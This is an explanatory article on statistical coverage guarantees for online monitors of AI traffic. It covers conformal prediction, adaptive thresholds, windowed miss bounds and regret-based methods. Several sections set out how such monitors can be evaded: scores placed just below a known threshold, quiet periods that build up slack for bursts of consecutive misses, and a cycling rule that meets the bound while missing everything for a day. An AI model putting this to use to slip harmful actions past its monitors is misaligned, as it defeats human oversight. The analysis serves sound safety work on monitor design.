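# What windowed coverage guarantees still let online AI monitors miss

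## How an online monitor gets a coverage guarantee

An online monitor is a program that checks the traffic of a deployed AI system item by item while the system runs. An item may be a user's request to a chatbot or an action that an AI agent is about to take on a computer. A classifier gives each item a suspicion score. If the score is at or above an alarm threshold, the monitor escalates the item by sending it to review or blocking it. A lower threshold catches more harmful items but also produces more false alarms, which take up reviewers' time and interrupt legitimate users.

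The operator of such a monitor wants to be able to state how much harmful content it lets through. A harmful item that the monitor does not escalate is a miss, and the monitor's coverage is the share of rounds without a miss. Accuracy on a test set does not guarantee next month's coverage, because the inputs may change, especially as people try to evade the monitor. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, turns any classifier's scores into a threshold with a stated coverage. Its online versions adjust the threshold as labels arrive, and their guarantee holds even when the inputs change. Most of the difficulties with this guarantee arise because it applies only to average coverage over many rounds.

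Suppose a monitor gives each request a score from 0 to 1, and its operator tolerates a miss rate of α = 0.05. Each request is one round, numbered t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and every round counts towards the average miss rate. The threshold at round t is λ_t, and e_t is 1 if the round is a miss and 0 otherwise.

### A threshold taken from past scores

Conformal prediction gives each new input a set of candidate answers that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α. A monitor can use the same method to set its threshold for escalating requests. Suppose reviewers have labelled 199 past requests as harmful, and the operator sets the threshold at the tenth-lowest of their suspicion scores. If nothing sets a new harmful request apart from the earlier ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses it only if it takes one of the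 ten lowest, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%. With n past harmful requests, the threshold is the score in place α(n + 1), rounded down. When α is 5% and there are fewer than 19 examples, that place is zero, and the only threshold that keeps the guarantee is one that escalates everything.

The argument holds however good or bad the classifier is. A bad classifier gets the same 5%, but with a very low threshold and many false alarms. The step "equally likely to take any place" does depend on a condition, called exchangeability. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (Principato and Stoltz, 2026) defines random variables as exchangeable if every reordering of them has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed source satisfy this definition. For the monitor, exchangeability means that the order in which the requests arrived must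 carry no information, and the newest request must look like a random pick from the whole set.

Traffic to a public AI system often violates this. A new jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training) spreads within days, and the harmful requests that follow have lower scores than the 199 in the file. The ranking argument then gives no bound at all. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, show what this looks like in finance. They built prediction intervals for the volatility of stock prices, with a target coverage of 90%, and refreshed the past scores every day from the previous 1,250 trading days. For Fannie Mae the intervals still fell far short of the target during the 2008 crisis. (They displayed four of the twelve stocks they examined, picked because the failure there was clear.)

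In a smaller example from AI agents, Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, used held-out data to set the thresholds of several monitors so that they would raise false alarms in 10% of cases. On the test data, the rate was between 18.7% and 20.0%, about twice the target. Gao labels the test set's support insufficient because the set was small, and these errors are false alarms, whereas a safety guarantee would concern misses.

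### Letting the threshold move

Gibbs and Candès proposed to correct the setting after every round, and called the method adaptive conformal inference. In their version the quantity that moves is the nominal error level, from which the method then computes a threshold. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, analyse a form that moves the threshold directly, and that form suits a monitor better:

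λ_{t+1} = min(1, λ_t + η(α − e_t))

Here η is the step size, set to 0.01 in the running case. After a miss the threshold falls by η(1 − α) = 0.0095. After any other round it creeps up by ηα = 0.0005. Three rounds, starting from a threshold of 0.80, go like this:

| Round | Threshold | Score | Harmful? | Result | e_t | Next threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8000 | 0.35 | no | let through | 0 | 0.8005 |
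| 2 | 0.8005 | 0.62 | yes | let through, a miss | 1 | 0.7910 |
| 3 | 0.7910 | 0.91 | yes | escalated | 0 | 0.7915 |

One miss lowers the threshold as far as nineteen other rounds raise it. The threshold therefore falls over time if more than one round in twenty is a miss, and the monitor escalates more to reviewers. If misses are rarer than that, the threshold rises and reviewers have less to check.

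The step size sets how fast the method adapts. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments because it gave fairly stable paths and still followed the shifts they saw. Susmann, Chambaz and Josse (2023) describe the same trade-off in *AdaptiveConformal*, where the method adapts too slowly with a small step and swings widely with a large one.

### The long-run bound

The guarantee comes from adding up the update. The cap at 1 can only lower the threshold, so every round satisfies λ_{t+1} ≤ λ_t + η(α − e_t). Sum this over rounds 1 to T and the thresholds in between cancel. Writing M_T for the number of misses so far, what remains is

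λ_{T+1} ≤ λ_1 + η(αT − M_T), or M_T ≤ αT + (λ_1 − λ_{T+1})/η.

It only remains to ask how low the threshold can go. A miss needs a score below the threshold, and no score is below 0, so a miss can happen only while the threshold is above 0. A single miss lowers it by η(1 − α). The threshold therefore never drops below −η(1 − α), and if it started between 0 and 1,

M_T ≤ αT + 1/η + (1 − α).

In the running example, the right-hand side is 0.05T + 100.95. The monitor has therefore missed at most 600 of the first 10,000 requests (6.0%), and at most 50,100 of the first million (5.01%). The excess over 5% is at most about 101 misses however large T gets, so its maximum effect on the miss rate shrinks in proportion to 1/T. For scores between 0 and B, Gui and colleagues bound this excess by (B + η)/η, which is 101 here.

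Nothing in this derivation mentions where the requests come from. They may drift or jump, and an attacker who knows the current threshold may choose them one by one. The proof uses only the range of the scores and the fact that the update was applied to the true value of e_t each time. (That last condition is a strong one for a monitor, since someone has to find out about the misses.)

Gibbs and Candès prove a two-sided version, in which the miss rate also cannot stay below α. Their argument relies on an empty prediction set always being wrong, which makes errors certain at one end of the scale. A monitor that counts every request has no such limit, because a harmless request cannot be a miss however high the threshold is. This is why the threshold is capped. Without the cap, 10,000 quiet rounds would raise the threshold from 0.80 to 5.80, and the monitor would then have to miss more than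 500 harmful requests before it could escalate anything again. The long-run bound would still hold despite those misses.

Without exchangeability, the guarantee no longer applies to any particular request. The ranked list gave each new harmful request a 5% chance of being missed. Principato and Stoltz write that the online setting replaces this probability for each point with an average over all points. In the table above, a harmful request with a score of 0.62 in round 4 would certainly be missed again, which the bound allows.

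The adaptive monitor also has a drawback when the data are well behaved. Suppose an ideal monitor misses each round independently with probability exactly 5%. Over a million rounds, its count of misses has a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95 × 1,000,000), or about 218, so roughly a third of the time it would exceed the expected 50,000 by more than the 101 allowed to the adaptive monitor. The adaptive monitor can stay within that limit only by moving its threshold to offset chance variation. Gui and colleagues show that a guarantee this tight makes such adjustments unavoidable. If the miss rate over T rounds must stay within a constant times T^(−β) of the target on every possible sequence, a well-designed algorithm performs no worse on independent data than it would without this requirement for β up to 1/2. Above 1/2, the number of rounds on which it must depart from an ideal rule grows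 at least as fast as T^β. A constant step size corresponds to β = 1, the strictest case, and the chance of a miss on the next round keeps fluctuating even if the traffic never changes.

### A rule that meets the bound without looking

A useless monitor can easily satisfy the long-run bound. Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) describe how in a footnote to *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, and call it cheating. The method outputs the set of all possible answers on a share 1 − α of the rounds and the empty set on the rest, so its coverage is 1 − α. Susmann and colleagues have a version for a 50% target that alternates between the two sets. In the running case, the monitor escalates nineteen of every twenty requests without reading their scores, and its miss rate is at most 5% on any data.

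The cycle can be any length. For example, if traffic is equal each day, a monitor that escalates everything for nineteen days and nothing on the twentieth never has a running miss rate above 5%. But an attacker can get every request through on the twentieth day, so any k = 500 consecutive requests from that day may contain 500 misses, when the target would allow 25.

This rule fully satisfies the long-run bound, so meeting the bound is not enough to make a monitor trustworthy. Nobody would deploy the rule on purpose, and the adaptive update does not behave this way on ordinary traffic. Bastani and colleagues require the right coverage separately on the rounds that used each threshold, a test the cheating rule fails. Susmann and colleagues look at regret, which compares the thresholds used with the best fixed threshold in hindsight and is infinite for their alternating rule. A more direct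 way to keep a monitor from failing for a whole day is to bound the misses in every stretch of k consecutive rounds.

### Other losses, and which rounds to count

So far a miss has counted as 1 whatever it let through. Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, extend the adaptive update to any bounded loss, a method known as online risk control. The operator chooses a loss ℓ_t and a tolerated average r, and the monitor's update becomes

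λ_{t+1} = min(1, λ_t + η(r − ℓ_t)).

If the most cautious setting keeps the loss below r, the summation works almost unchanged, and Feldman and colleagues again get an error of order 1/T. An operator could assign a loss of 1 to missing a request for help with a weapon and 0.1 to missing an insult. The average then counts ten missed insults the same as one missed weapon request, and the operator has to justify that weighting.

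Two of the paper's experiments show why the choice of loss matters. The first put an interval around the estimated distance of every pixel in a video taken from a car. Holding the share of pixels whose intervals missed the true distance to 20% per image, on average, left the centre of the image badly covered (60% of its pixels or fewer) in 17% of the frames. Adding that failure as a second loss, with a limit of 10%, reduced its rate to 9.9% and raised overall coverage to about 85.6%, above the 80% target. The second experiment used a loss that counts how many errors have occurred in a row. On five real time series, controlling ordinary coverage at 90% left this count higher than it would be for a model that knew the true distribution. Controlling the count itself brought it down to the chosen level, and coverage stayed valid. Both experiments still guarantee only long-run averages, though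 of more useful losses.

The operator must also decide which rounds enter the average. In the running case, every request counts. The operator could instead count only the requests that reviewers later label harmful, and update the threshold only on those rounds. α would then limit the share of harmful requests that get through, as it did with the ranked list of 199. The two miss rates differ greatly when harm is rare. If 1% of requests are harmful, a monitor that never escalates anything has a miss rate of 1% when every request counts and 100% when only harmful ones do.

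### Monitors in 2026

Recent work on monitoring language models mostly uses the older of these two ideas, the fixed threshold. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) calibrate one threshold on labelled held-out data and assume that this data is exchangeable with deployment data. "Online" in their title means that the monitor reads an answer while the model is still writing it; the threshold never moves. Their score measures safety, so the alarm goes off when the score falls below the threshold. They offer two kinds of guarantee, for either false alarms or misses. One holds on average over calibration sets, and the other, which is stricter, holds for all but a small share of them. In their tests on mathematical problems, the miss rate stayed at the level they had set, but there were many false alarms when that level was low. When they limited false alarms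 instead, the share of harmful answers caught depended heavily on the classifier. The monitor caught nearly all of them on a dataset for which its classifier had been trained, but fewer than 80% on conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model into harmful replies.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) gives an online guarantee for something close to a safety monitor. Skalse, Pona and colleagues tested their method on safety prompts rewritten to mislead the classifier. Their bound concerns expected coverage over the whole run, so it does not limit the misses in a shorter stretch.

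These experiments and Gao's all use benchmark data, and none documents a monitor in use at an AI developer. The closest thing to evidence on current practice is a remark by Schirmer and colleagues that, to their knowledge, no existing monitoring tool for language models guarantees its rate of missed detections. They may not know of every tool, so some developer could be running a monitor with an online or windowed guarantee.

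## Guarantees over windows and how strong each kind is

The adaptive update already limits the misses in every stretch of requests, because the proof of the long-run bound works from any starting round. The limit is less useful for short windows because its slack, the number of misses it allows beyond the target of αk in a window of k requests, is large there. Several newer methods adapt faster after a change, but most of their proofs concern regret. Regret measures how good the thresholds were, and low regret in a window does not limit the misses in it.

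### The window bound for a constant step size

Take any k consecutive requests, starting at round s, and let M be the number of misses among them. Summing the update over these rounds, as before, gives

λ_{s+k} ≤ λ_s + η(αk − M), or M ≤ αk + (λ_s − λ_{s+k})/η.

The cap keeps λ_s at or below 1, and the threshold never drops below −η(1 − α). Therefore

M ≤ αk + 1/η + 1 − α.

In the running example, the bound is 25 + 100.95 = 125.95, so the monitor misses at most 125 of any 500 consecutive requests, a rate of 25%, or five times the target. It reaches this maximum if the threshold is at 1 and the next 500 requests are all harmful with a score of 0.

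The slack of 100.95 is the same for every window length, so it matters less as the window grows. A window of 106 requests or fewer gets no protection, because the bound is at least as large as the window. In 1,000 requests, the monitor may miss up to 150, or 15%. The slack falls to one percentage point when the window holds about 10,100 requests.

A larger step reduces the slack. With η = 0.1, the slack is 10.95, and the limit for 500 requests falls to 35 misses, or 7%. But a single miss then lowers the threshold by 0.095, which is enough to send many more harmless requests to reviewers.

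Without the cap, λ_s could climb far above 1 in a quiet period, and the slack would grow with it.

Fang (2026), in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*, proves almost the same result for the original form of adaptive conformal inference. The slack in Proposition 4.1 is 1/η + 1 + α, or 101.05 in the running example. The original method doesn't cap the error level, so the level can rise one step above 1. The prediction set is then empty and certain to be wrong, which brings the level back down. This overshoot and a slightly looser lower limit account for the difference of 0.1.

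Both bounds count the misses that actually happened. Fang is more concerned with the chance of a miss at each round, given everything known beforehand, since a poor threshold can have a lucky week. In simulations with α = 0.05, a step size of 0.01 and two shifts in the data, the running average of this chance rose above 5% at some point in almost all of 500 runs. A bound on its average over a window needs a statistical margin on top of the slack. The margin has to hold at every moment of an endless run, so it grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of rounds so far. One of Fang's formulas, at 95% confidence and with a miss rate near 5%, gives about 1,900 misses after a million rounds, far more than a window of 500 can contain. (Fang also has a version with no excess at all, which abstains from giving an informative answer when it has no room for another miss.)

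### What shrinking steps do to late windows

A constant step keeps the threshold moving even when the traffic never changes. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) shows that when the data are independent draws from one source, a constant step makes the coverage at individual rounds keep returning to both 0 and 1. If the step shrinks over time, for example as η_t = t^(−0.6), the threshold settles at the right value. The shrinking step still has a long-run guarantee on arbitrary data. For scores between 0 and B, coverage over T rounds differs from 1 − α by at most (B + η_1)/(η_T T). With B = 1 and the steps above, that bound is 0.8 percentage points after a million rounds.

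The same calculation can start at a later round. Dividing each update by its own step gives e_t − α ≤ (λ_t − λ_{t+1})/η_t. Summing this from round a to round b and collecting the terms for each threshold gives

M − αk ≤ λ_a/η_a + Σ λ_t(1/η_t − 1/η_{t−1}) − λ_{b+1}/η_b,

where the sum runs from a + 1 to b. No threshold exceeds 1 and 1/η_t only grows, so the first two parts together come to at most 1/η_b. If the window ends with a miss, the last part adds at most 1 − α, and non-misses after that only lower the excess. The result is

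M ≤ αk + 1/η_b + 1 − α.

This is the earlier bound with the window's last step size in place of η. The step t^(−0.6) falls below 0.01 at about round 2,150, after which the slack is larger than in the running example. By about round 28,800, the bound no longer protects a window of 500 requests. At round one million, the slack is about 3,980 misses, so a window needs roughly 398,000 requests to guarantee an excess of at most one percentage point. The long-run average can hide these misses, because 4,000 more barely change an average over a million rounds.

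Experiments by Angelopoulos and colleagues show a milder form of the same trade-off. They compared a step size that shrinks as t^(−0.6) with a constant step of 0.05, at a target of 90%, on electricity demand in New South Wales and on a shuffled set of ImageNet photographs. Over rolling windows of 1,000 points, the constant step kept coverage closer to 90%. They do not regard this as an advantage, because after several errors in a row, which can happen by chance, the constant step produces overly wide prediction sets to make up for them. Coverage with the shrinking step fluctuated no more than with the best single threshold chosen in hindsight. This is a good argument for a forecaster, but an operator who has promised a limit on misses in every window needs some of that overcorrection, because chance alone can break the limit.

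They also allow the step to increase again when the data seem to have shifted. That would reduce the slack from then on, but someone has to notice the shift first, and the theorem for this version still covers only averages that start at round 1.

### Why low regret is not coverage

Regret needs a loss that shows how far a threshold was from the right place. For each request, let r_t be the highest threshold that would have avoided a miss. This is the request's score if it is harmful, and 1 if it is harmless. The pinball loss of a threshold λ is

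- (1 − α)(λ − r_t) if λ is above r_t, which means a miss;
- α(r_t − λ) if λ is at or below r_t.

With a threshold of 0.80, a harmful request with a score of 0.62 has a loss of 0.95 × 0.18 = 0.171, and a harmless request has a loss of 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01. The slope of the loss is e_t − α, which is 1 − α after a miss and −α otherwise. The adaptive update subtracts η times this slope from the threshold, which moves the threshold downhill on the loss. Regret over a window is the total loss of the thresholds used minus the total loss of the best fixed threshold for that window.

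Coverage depends on the average slope of the loss, and regret on its size, so one can be good while the other is bad. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows this for the cheating rule described earlier. Suppose that every request is harmful and scores 0.5. The rule keeps its miss rate at 5%, but a fixed threshold of 0.5 would have had no loss, so the rule's regret grows by 0.0475 every round.

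The opposite case is more worrying for a monitor. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (Liu, Dobriban and Orabona, 2026) discusses a predictor whose intervals are always too wide by 1/√t. Its regret grows only as √T, yet its coverage stays at 100% instead of approaching the target. Intervals that are too wide err on the safe side, but a similar error can occur in the unsafe direction. Suppose again that every request is harmful with a score of 0.5, and that the threshold at round t is 0.5 + 0.1/√t, so every request gets through. The regret in any window of 500 rounds is still less than 4.3, and near round one million it is below 0.05. A bound of order √k on the regret in every window of k rounds therefore does not rule out a monitor that misses everything, because a narrow miss adds almost nothing to the loss even though the harmful request gets through.

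Liu and colleagues identify a stricter quantity, linearised regret, that does imply coverage. It replaces each difference in loss with the slope times the distance, (e_t − α)(λ_t − u), where u is the fixed comparison threshold. If the sum stays within a suitable bound for every real u, the slopes must nearly cancel, because otherwise the sum would exceed the bound for some distant u. The example above fails this test for any u below 0.5. Their theorem gives coverage over the whole run but sets no separate limit for each window.

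### Experts with limited lifetimes

Bhatnagar and colleagues wanted low regret in every window at once, whatever its length. Their method, strongly adaptive online conformal prediction (SAOCP), runs many simple threshold rules, called experts, side by side and combines them.

A new expert starts at every round, using the previous round's threshold. Its lifetime is the largest power of two that divides the round number, multiplied by a constant. If the constant is 1, the expert from round 12 lasts four rounds, the one from round 13 lasts one, and the one from round 16 lasts sixteen. At round one million, at most about twenty experts are running. The short-lived experts are little affected by old traffic, while the long-lived ones are steadier. Any window can be split into a few pieces, each beginning when some expert starts and ending before that expert expires.

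Each expert runs gradient descent on the pinball loss, with a step size that shrinks as the sum of its squared gradients grows. Bhatnagar and colleagues call this rule scale-free online gradient descent (SF-OGD) and also test it alone.

The weights come from a betting scheme. After each label, the method compares each expert's loss with the combined threshold's loss and treats the difference as the outcome of a bet on that expert. The expert's weight is its average advantage so far, multiplied by the money these bets would have earned. Negative weights are set to zero, and a further factor gives more weight to experts that started earlier. The next threshold is the weighted average of the experts' thresholds.

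For scores between 0 and 1, the regret over every window of k rounds in a run of T is at most

15√(k(log T + 1)).

No method can do much better than √k in general, but the constant is large. For k = 500 and T = 1,000,000, the bound is about 1,290, while the total loss over 500 rounds cannot exceed 475. The bound is informative only for windows of about 3,700 requests or more.

The results on coverage are weaker. Without assumptions about the data, SF-OGD's coverage error over the whole run is of order α^(−2) T^(−1/4) log T. This shrinks much more slowly than the 1/T rate of the constant step, and the factor α^(−2) is 400 in the running example. For SAOCP, Bhatnagar and colleagues analyse a variant that picks one expert at random instead of averaging. The variant's bound tends to zero only if the experts' weights and slopes change smoothly enough.

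They prove coverage on every window, but only if the distribution of the scores is sufficiently regular. Up to logarithmic factors, the error for a window of length k is then of order k^(−1/(2q)) plus a term for drift within the window. The value of q depends on the distribution and is at least 2. In the best case, with q = 2 and no drift, k^(−1/4) is 0.21 for a window of 500, ignoring constants. The plain update's excess in the same window is at most 0.20, without such assumptions.

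### Choosing among step sizes

*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2024) keeps the adaptive update and learns its step size. The best step size depends on how fast the data change, which nobody knows in advance. The paper's procedure, dynamically-tuned adaptive conformal inference (DtACI), runs eight copies of the update with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128, each double the last. Each copy adjusts its own setting according to the errors it would have made.

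All copies begin with equal weight. After each round, the method multiplies each copy's weight by a factor that falls exponentially with that copy's pinball loss. It then takes a small share of the total weight (0.001 for a window of 500 rounds) and spreads it evenly over the eight copies. This keeps every copy's weight from getting too close to zero, so a copy with a large step size that did badly in a calm year can regain influence soon after a sudden change. The final setting is either the weighted average of the copies' settings or one copy's setting, drawn at random using the same weights.

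Gibbs and Candès compare their method's loss with that of an ideal setting that can change over time. Over a window of k rounds, the excess loss is of order √(k log k), plus a term that grows with the total change in the ideal setting. This guarantee holds for every window of length k, but the user must choose k in advance because the method's weighting depends on it. SAOCP's guarantee covers windows of all lengths at once.

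Turning a bound on loss into a bound on coverage requires two further assumptions. First, given the past, the quantity corresponding to r_t must have a probability density that stays above some positive level over its whole range, so that a small excess loss means the setting is close to the ideal. Second, the chance of an error must change smoothly with the setting, so that a setting close to the ideal has nearly the right coverage. With no drift, the typical gap in coverage then shrinks as (log k/k)^(1/4).

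Both assumptions are reasonable for stock prices. An attacker who places every score just below the threshold violates the first assumption. Ordinary traffic also violates it when every request is counted, because r_t is exactly 1 for all harmless requests. Counting only harmful requests would fix the problem with ordinary traffic but not the one with attackers.

Gibbs and Candès prove long-run coverage only for a version in which the learning rate and the share spread evenly both shrink to zero, which makes the method slower to react. They recommend keeping both constant and accept a small bias in the long-run average, which they found made little practical difference in their examples.

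### Local coverage in experiments

Both methods did better in tests than their theorems guarantee. Bhatnagar and colleagues used 5,111 time series, most from the M4 forecasting competition, with 120 test points each and a target coverage of 90%. For each series, they found the window of 20 points whose error rate was furthest from 10%, then averaged these distances. The table shows three of their comparisons, with forecasts from boosted decision trees or Prophet, a standard forecasting model. Step-size aggregation is an earlier version of Gibbs and Candès's method.

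| Method | Hourly data, trees | Daily data, trees | Daily data, Prophet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile of all past scores | 0.252 | 0.466 | 0.614 |
| Step-size aggregation | 0.180 | 0.308 | 0.397 |
| Step-size aggregation, applied directly to the threshold | 0.163 | 0.240 | 0.210 |
| SF-OGD | 0.154 | 0.246 | 0.220 |
| SAOCP | 0.143 | 0.213 | 0.172 |

An error rate cannot be more than 0.10 below a target of 0.10, so average deviations above 0.10 reflect windows with too many errors. On the hourly data, SAOCP's worst window had about five errors in 20 and the simplest method's had about seven, while the target allows two. Some of this excess is chance, because even a perfect method with independent errors would usually have a window with at least four. SF-OGD was slightly better than SAOCP on the hourly data with Prophet.

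In a second test, Bhatnagar and colleagues switched between clean and heavily corrupted photographs every 500 images. SAOCP and SF-OGD kept coverage closest to 90% over windows of 100 images, and their advantage was clearest when the change was sudden.

Gibbs and Candès tested DtACI on a simulated series whose mean made small jumps, then jumps twenty times as large, then small ones again. DtACI raised its step size in the middle period and lowered it afterwards. Another method, which weighs all past losses about equally, increased its step size late and then kept it large, and it had large coverage errors in the last period. On four stocks, DtACI's coverage over 500-day windows stayed near its 90% target throughout.

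In a more recent comparison, Liu and colleagues ran several methods on the share price of American Express from 2008 to 2018, with a coverage target of 95%. DtACI covered 95.6% of days and never erred more than six days in a row, but its interval was infinitely wide on at least a tenth of the days, which is equivalent to a monitor escalating every request. SF-OGD covered 94.8% without infinite intervals, but Liu and colleagues had looked at the results when choosing its step size. Their own method needs no tuning and covered 93.2%, with at most four errors in a row.

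These series show how the methods respond to markets and corrupted images, but none of them contains an opponent. A monitor's guarantee also has to hold when someone chooses the requests to defeat it. The table below compares the guarantees, with slack in misses unless the table gives another unit.

| Guarantee | Window lengths | Slack | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses, constant step | All | 1/η + 1 − α, or 100.95 in the running example (Fang: 101.05) | None about the data; a correct label for every scored round |
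| Misses, step t^(−0.6) | All | t^0.6 + 1 − α at the window's last round t, or about 3,980 at round one million | The same |
| Average chance of a miss, constant step (Fang) | Any, by a rule fixed in advance | As for the constant step, plus a margin of at least order √t | The same; holds with a chosen probability |
| Regret, SAOCP | All at once | 15√(k(log T + 1)) in units of loss; no limit on misses | Scores between 0 and 1 |
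| Coverage, SAOCP | All | Order k^(1 − 1/(2q)), up to logarithms, plus drift | Regular score distribution |
| Regret, DtACI | One chosen length | Order √(k log k) in units of loss, plus drift; no limit on misses | None about the data |
| Coverage, DtACI | One chosen length | Order k^(3/4)(log k)^(1/4) in expected misses, plus drift | Density bounded below; chance of a miss changes smoothly with the setting |

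## Bursts of misses shorter than the window

A limit on the number of misses in a window does not limit where they fall. Suppose a monitor met its target with no slack, so that no 500 consecutive requests contained more than 25 misses. It could still miss requests 1 to 25, catch every harmful request among the next 475, and repeat the pattern from request 501. Every window of 500 requests would contain exactly 25 misses, just as it would if the monitor missed every twentieth request. For some harms, the two patterns are equally bad. But if the 25 consecutive misses are steps of one cyberattack, the attack may succeed, whereas a monitor that missed only every twentieth step would have caught it early.

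### Separate blocks and sliding windows

The limit is weaker when misses are counted in separate blocks, such as requests 1 to 500 and 501 to 1,000, though an operator may prefer blocks because each gives one figure for a report. The monitor could miss the last 25 requests of one block and the first 25 of the next, which makes 50 misses in a row, and both blocks would still show a miss rate of 5%. Counting from every starting point rules this out, since the window from request 476 to request 975 would contain all 50 misses. The bound for the adaptive update holds from every starting point, but an operator who resets the count each day could overlook a breach.

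Engineers who design control software use similar limits. A program that steers a machine has to finish each calculation by a deadline, but the machine can usually tolerate an occasional late result, so the engineers allow the program to miss at most m of any k consecutive deadlines. They call this limit a weakly hard constraint. In an example from *Probabilistic Safe WCET Estimation for Weakly Hard Real-Time Systems at Design Stages* (2023), a task misses its first two deadlines, which breaks a limit of one miss in four but satisfies a limit of two in four. A limit that allows two misses needs a further condition to rule out consecutive ones. *Real-Time scheduling* (2015) expresses the requirement "at most two in ten, but never two in a row" as a limit of two in ten combined with a limit of one in two.

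A monitor's operator could likewise add a limit of four misses in any five requests, which would rule out five in a row. But the monitor could still miss four requests, get one right, miss four more, and so on, fitting all 25 misses into 31 requests.

A shorter window can limit bursts more tightly at the same miss rate. Allowing at most one miss in any 20 requests is also a rate of 5%, but it keeps misses at least 20 requests apart. It also implies the limit of 25 in 500, because 500 requests consist of 25 groups of 20. In *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints*, Vreman, Pazzaglia and colleagues (2021) say that one constraint dominates another when every sequence satisfying the first also satisfies the second, as is the case here. With no slack, the longest possible burst is αk, so an operator could shorten bursts by shortening the window. This does not work with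 the adaptive update, because its slack is 100.95 misses whether the window is 20 requests or 500.

### The longest burst that a bound permits

A useful limit for every window length must include some slack. Without it, a window of one request would allow 0.05 misses, which means none. Fang proves that if the data can shift without warning, no method that always gives informative prediction sets can keep the chance of a miss below α in every round. For a monitor, this is because the next harmful request may score below any threshold above 0.

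A natural choice for the slack is C√k, where C is a constant, since random variation in a count grows with the square root of the number of rounds. If misses are independent and each has a probability of 5%, their number in k requests has a standard deviation of about 0.22√k. Suppose, then, that every window of k requests contains at most αk + C√k misses, for all k at once. A burst of b misses in a row fills a window of length b, so

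b ≤ αb + C√b, which gives b ≤ (C/(1 − α))².

A burst of this length also satisfies the bound for all other windows. Windows inside the burst are shorter, so the inequality holds for them too, and longer windows allow more misses. The results for α = 0.05 are below.

| C | Misses allowed in 500 requests | Longest run of misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 1 |
| 2 | 69 | 4 |
| 5 | 136 | 27 |
| 10 | 248 | 110 |

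The longest run of misses grows with the square of the constant C. C cannot be much smaller than 2, because even an ideal monitor with independent misses would have about six runs of four or more misses in a million requests, and a run of four requires C to be at least 1.9. With C = 2, a monitor would have hardly any bursts beyond those that chance produces.

None of the methods in the previous section guarantees such a bound on misses for arbitrary data. The √k bound of Bhatnagar and colleagues applies to regret. Even if it applied to misses, its constant of about 58 for a run of a million rounds would allow roughly 3,700 misses in a row.

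With the fixed slack S of the constant step, a run of b misses must satisfy b ≤ αb + S, so b ≤ S/(1 − α). With S = 100.95, the longest possible run is 106 misses. The limit for 500 requests was 125 misses, so in the worst case the monitor misses 106 requests in a row and 19 of the other 394, or about one in 20. A step size of 0.1 would reduce the longest possible run to 11.

### How quiet traffic stores up misses

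The adaptive monitor can produce a run of 106 misses only if its threshold starts at the ceiling of 1 and the harmful requests score 0. The length of a burst generally depends on both numbers. Suppose the threshold is λ, and harmful requests arrive one after another, all with the same score s. The monitor misses the first one if λ is above s. After n − 1 misses, the threshold has fallen to λ − (n − 1)η(1 − α), and the monitor misses the nth request if this is still above s. The number of misses in a row is therefore

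(λ − s)/(η(1 − α)), rounded up.

In the running example, the denominator is 0.0095.

Each harmless request raises the threshold by 0.0005, which lengthens the next burst. A threshold that starts at 0.5 reaches its ceiling after 1,000 harmless requests. The table shows how many harmful requests the monitor then misses in a row. The last column is for a threshold that also starts at 0.5 but has no ceiling.

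| Score of the harmful requests | Threshold at 0.5 | After 1,000 harmless requests, at the ceiling | After 10,000 harmless requests, no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 22 | 495 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 53 | 527 |
| 0 | 53 | 106 | 579 |

The monitor would have escalated the first request with a score of 0.8 before the quiet period, but afterwards it misses 22 such requests, although neither the classifier nor the requests have changed.

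Nineteen harmless requests offset one miss at any step size, but the step size determines how many later misses a full move of the threshold between 0 and 1 can offset. With η = 0.01, a full move takes 2,000 harmless requests and offsets about 105 misses. With η = 0.1, it takes 200 requests and offsets between 10 and 11 misses.

Without a ceiling on the threshold, the store of unused misses can grow without limit. The threshold then equals its starting value plus the step size times the number of unused misses, which is αt minus the misses so far, as Fang shows for the error level of the original adaptive method. In the table's last column, 474 harmful requests in a row would then get through even if each had the highest score of 1. With the ceiling, a harmful request with a score of 1 never gets through, and requests with lower scores get through only as often as the middle column shows.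 A lower ceiling would shorten bursts further. At 0.9, the monitor would miss 11 requests with a score of 0.8 instead of 22, but it would also escalate every harmless request that scores 0.9 or more, even when traffic is quiet.

Stricter limits on the running average can still allow bursts of misses. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) examines a limit on total misses that must hold after every query, so good performance later cannot make up for an earlier excess. But if misses may never exceed 5% of the requests so far, a monitor that misses nothing in its first 10,000 requests can then miss 526 in a row.

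A sliding-window limit does restrict how many unused misses a monitor can accumulate, because old ones expire. In Fang's version of adaptive conformal inference for such windows, the permitted error level rises when an old miss drops out of the window, but a long quiet period adds nothing beyond the window's own allowance. A monitor that enforced a limit of 25 misses in 500 requests this way could never accumulate more than 25, but it could use all 25 again as soon as the window had moved past the last burst.

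If the miss rate is measured over all requests and harm is rare, the threshold is near its ceiling most of the time. Even if 1% of requests are harmful and the monitor misses all of them, the threshold rises by an average of 0.0004 per request when it is below the ceiling, because a 1% miss rate is well under the 5% target. The bursts of 22, 53 and 106 misses are therefore the normal outcome for an attack that begins on an ordinary day.

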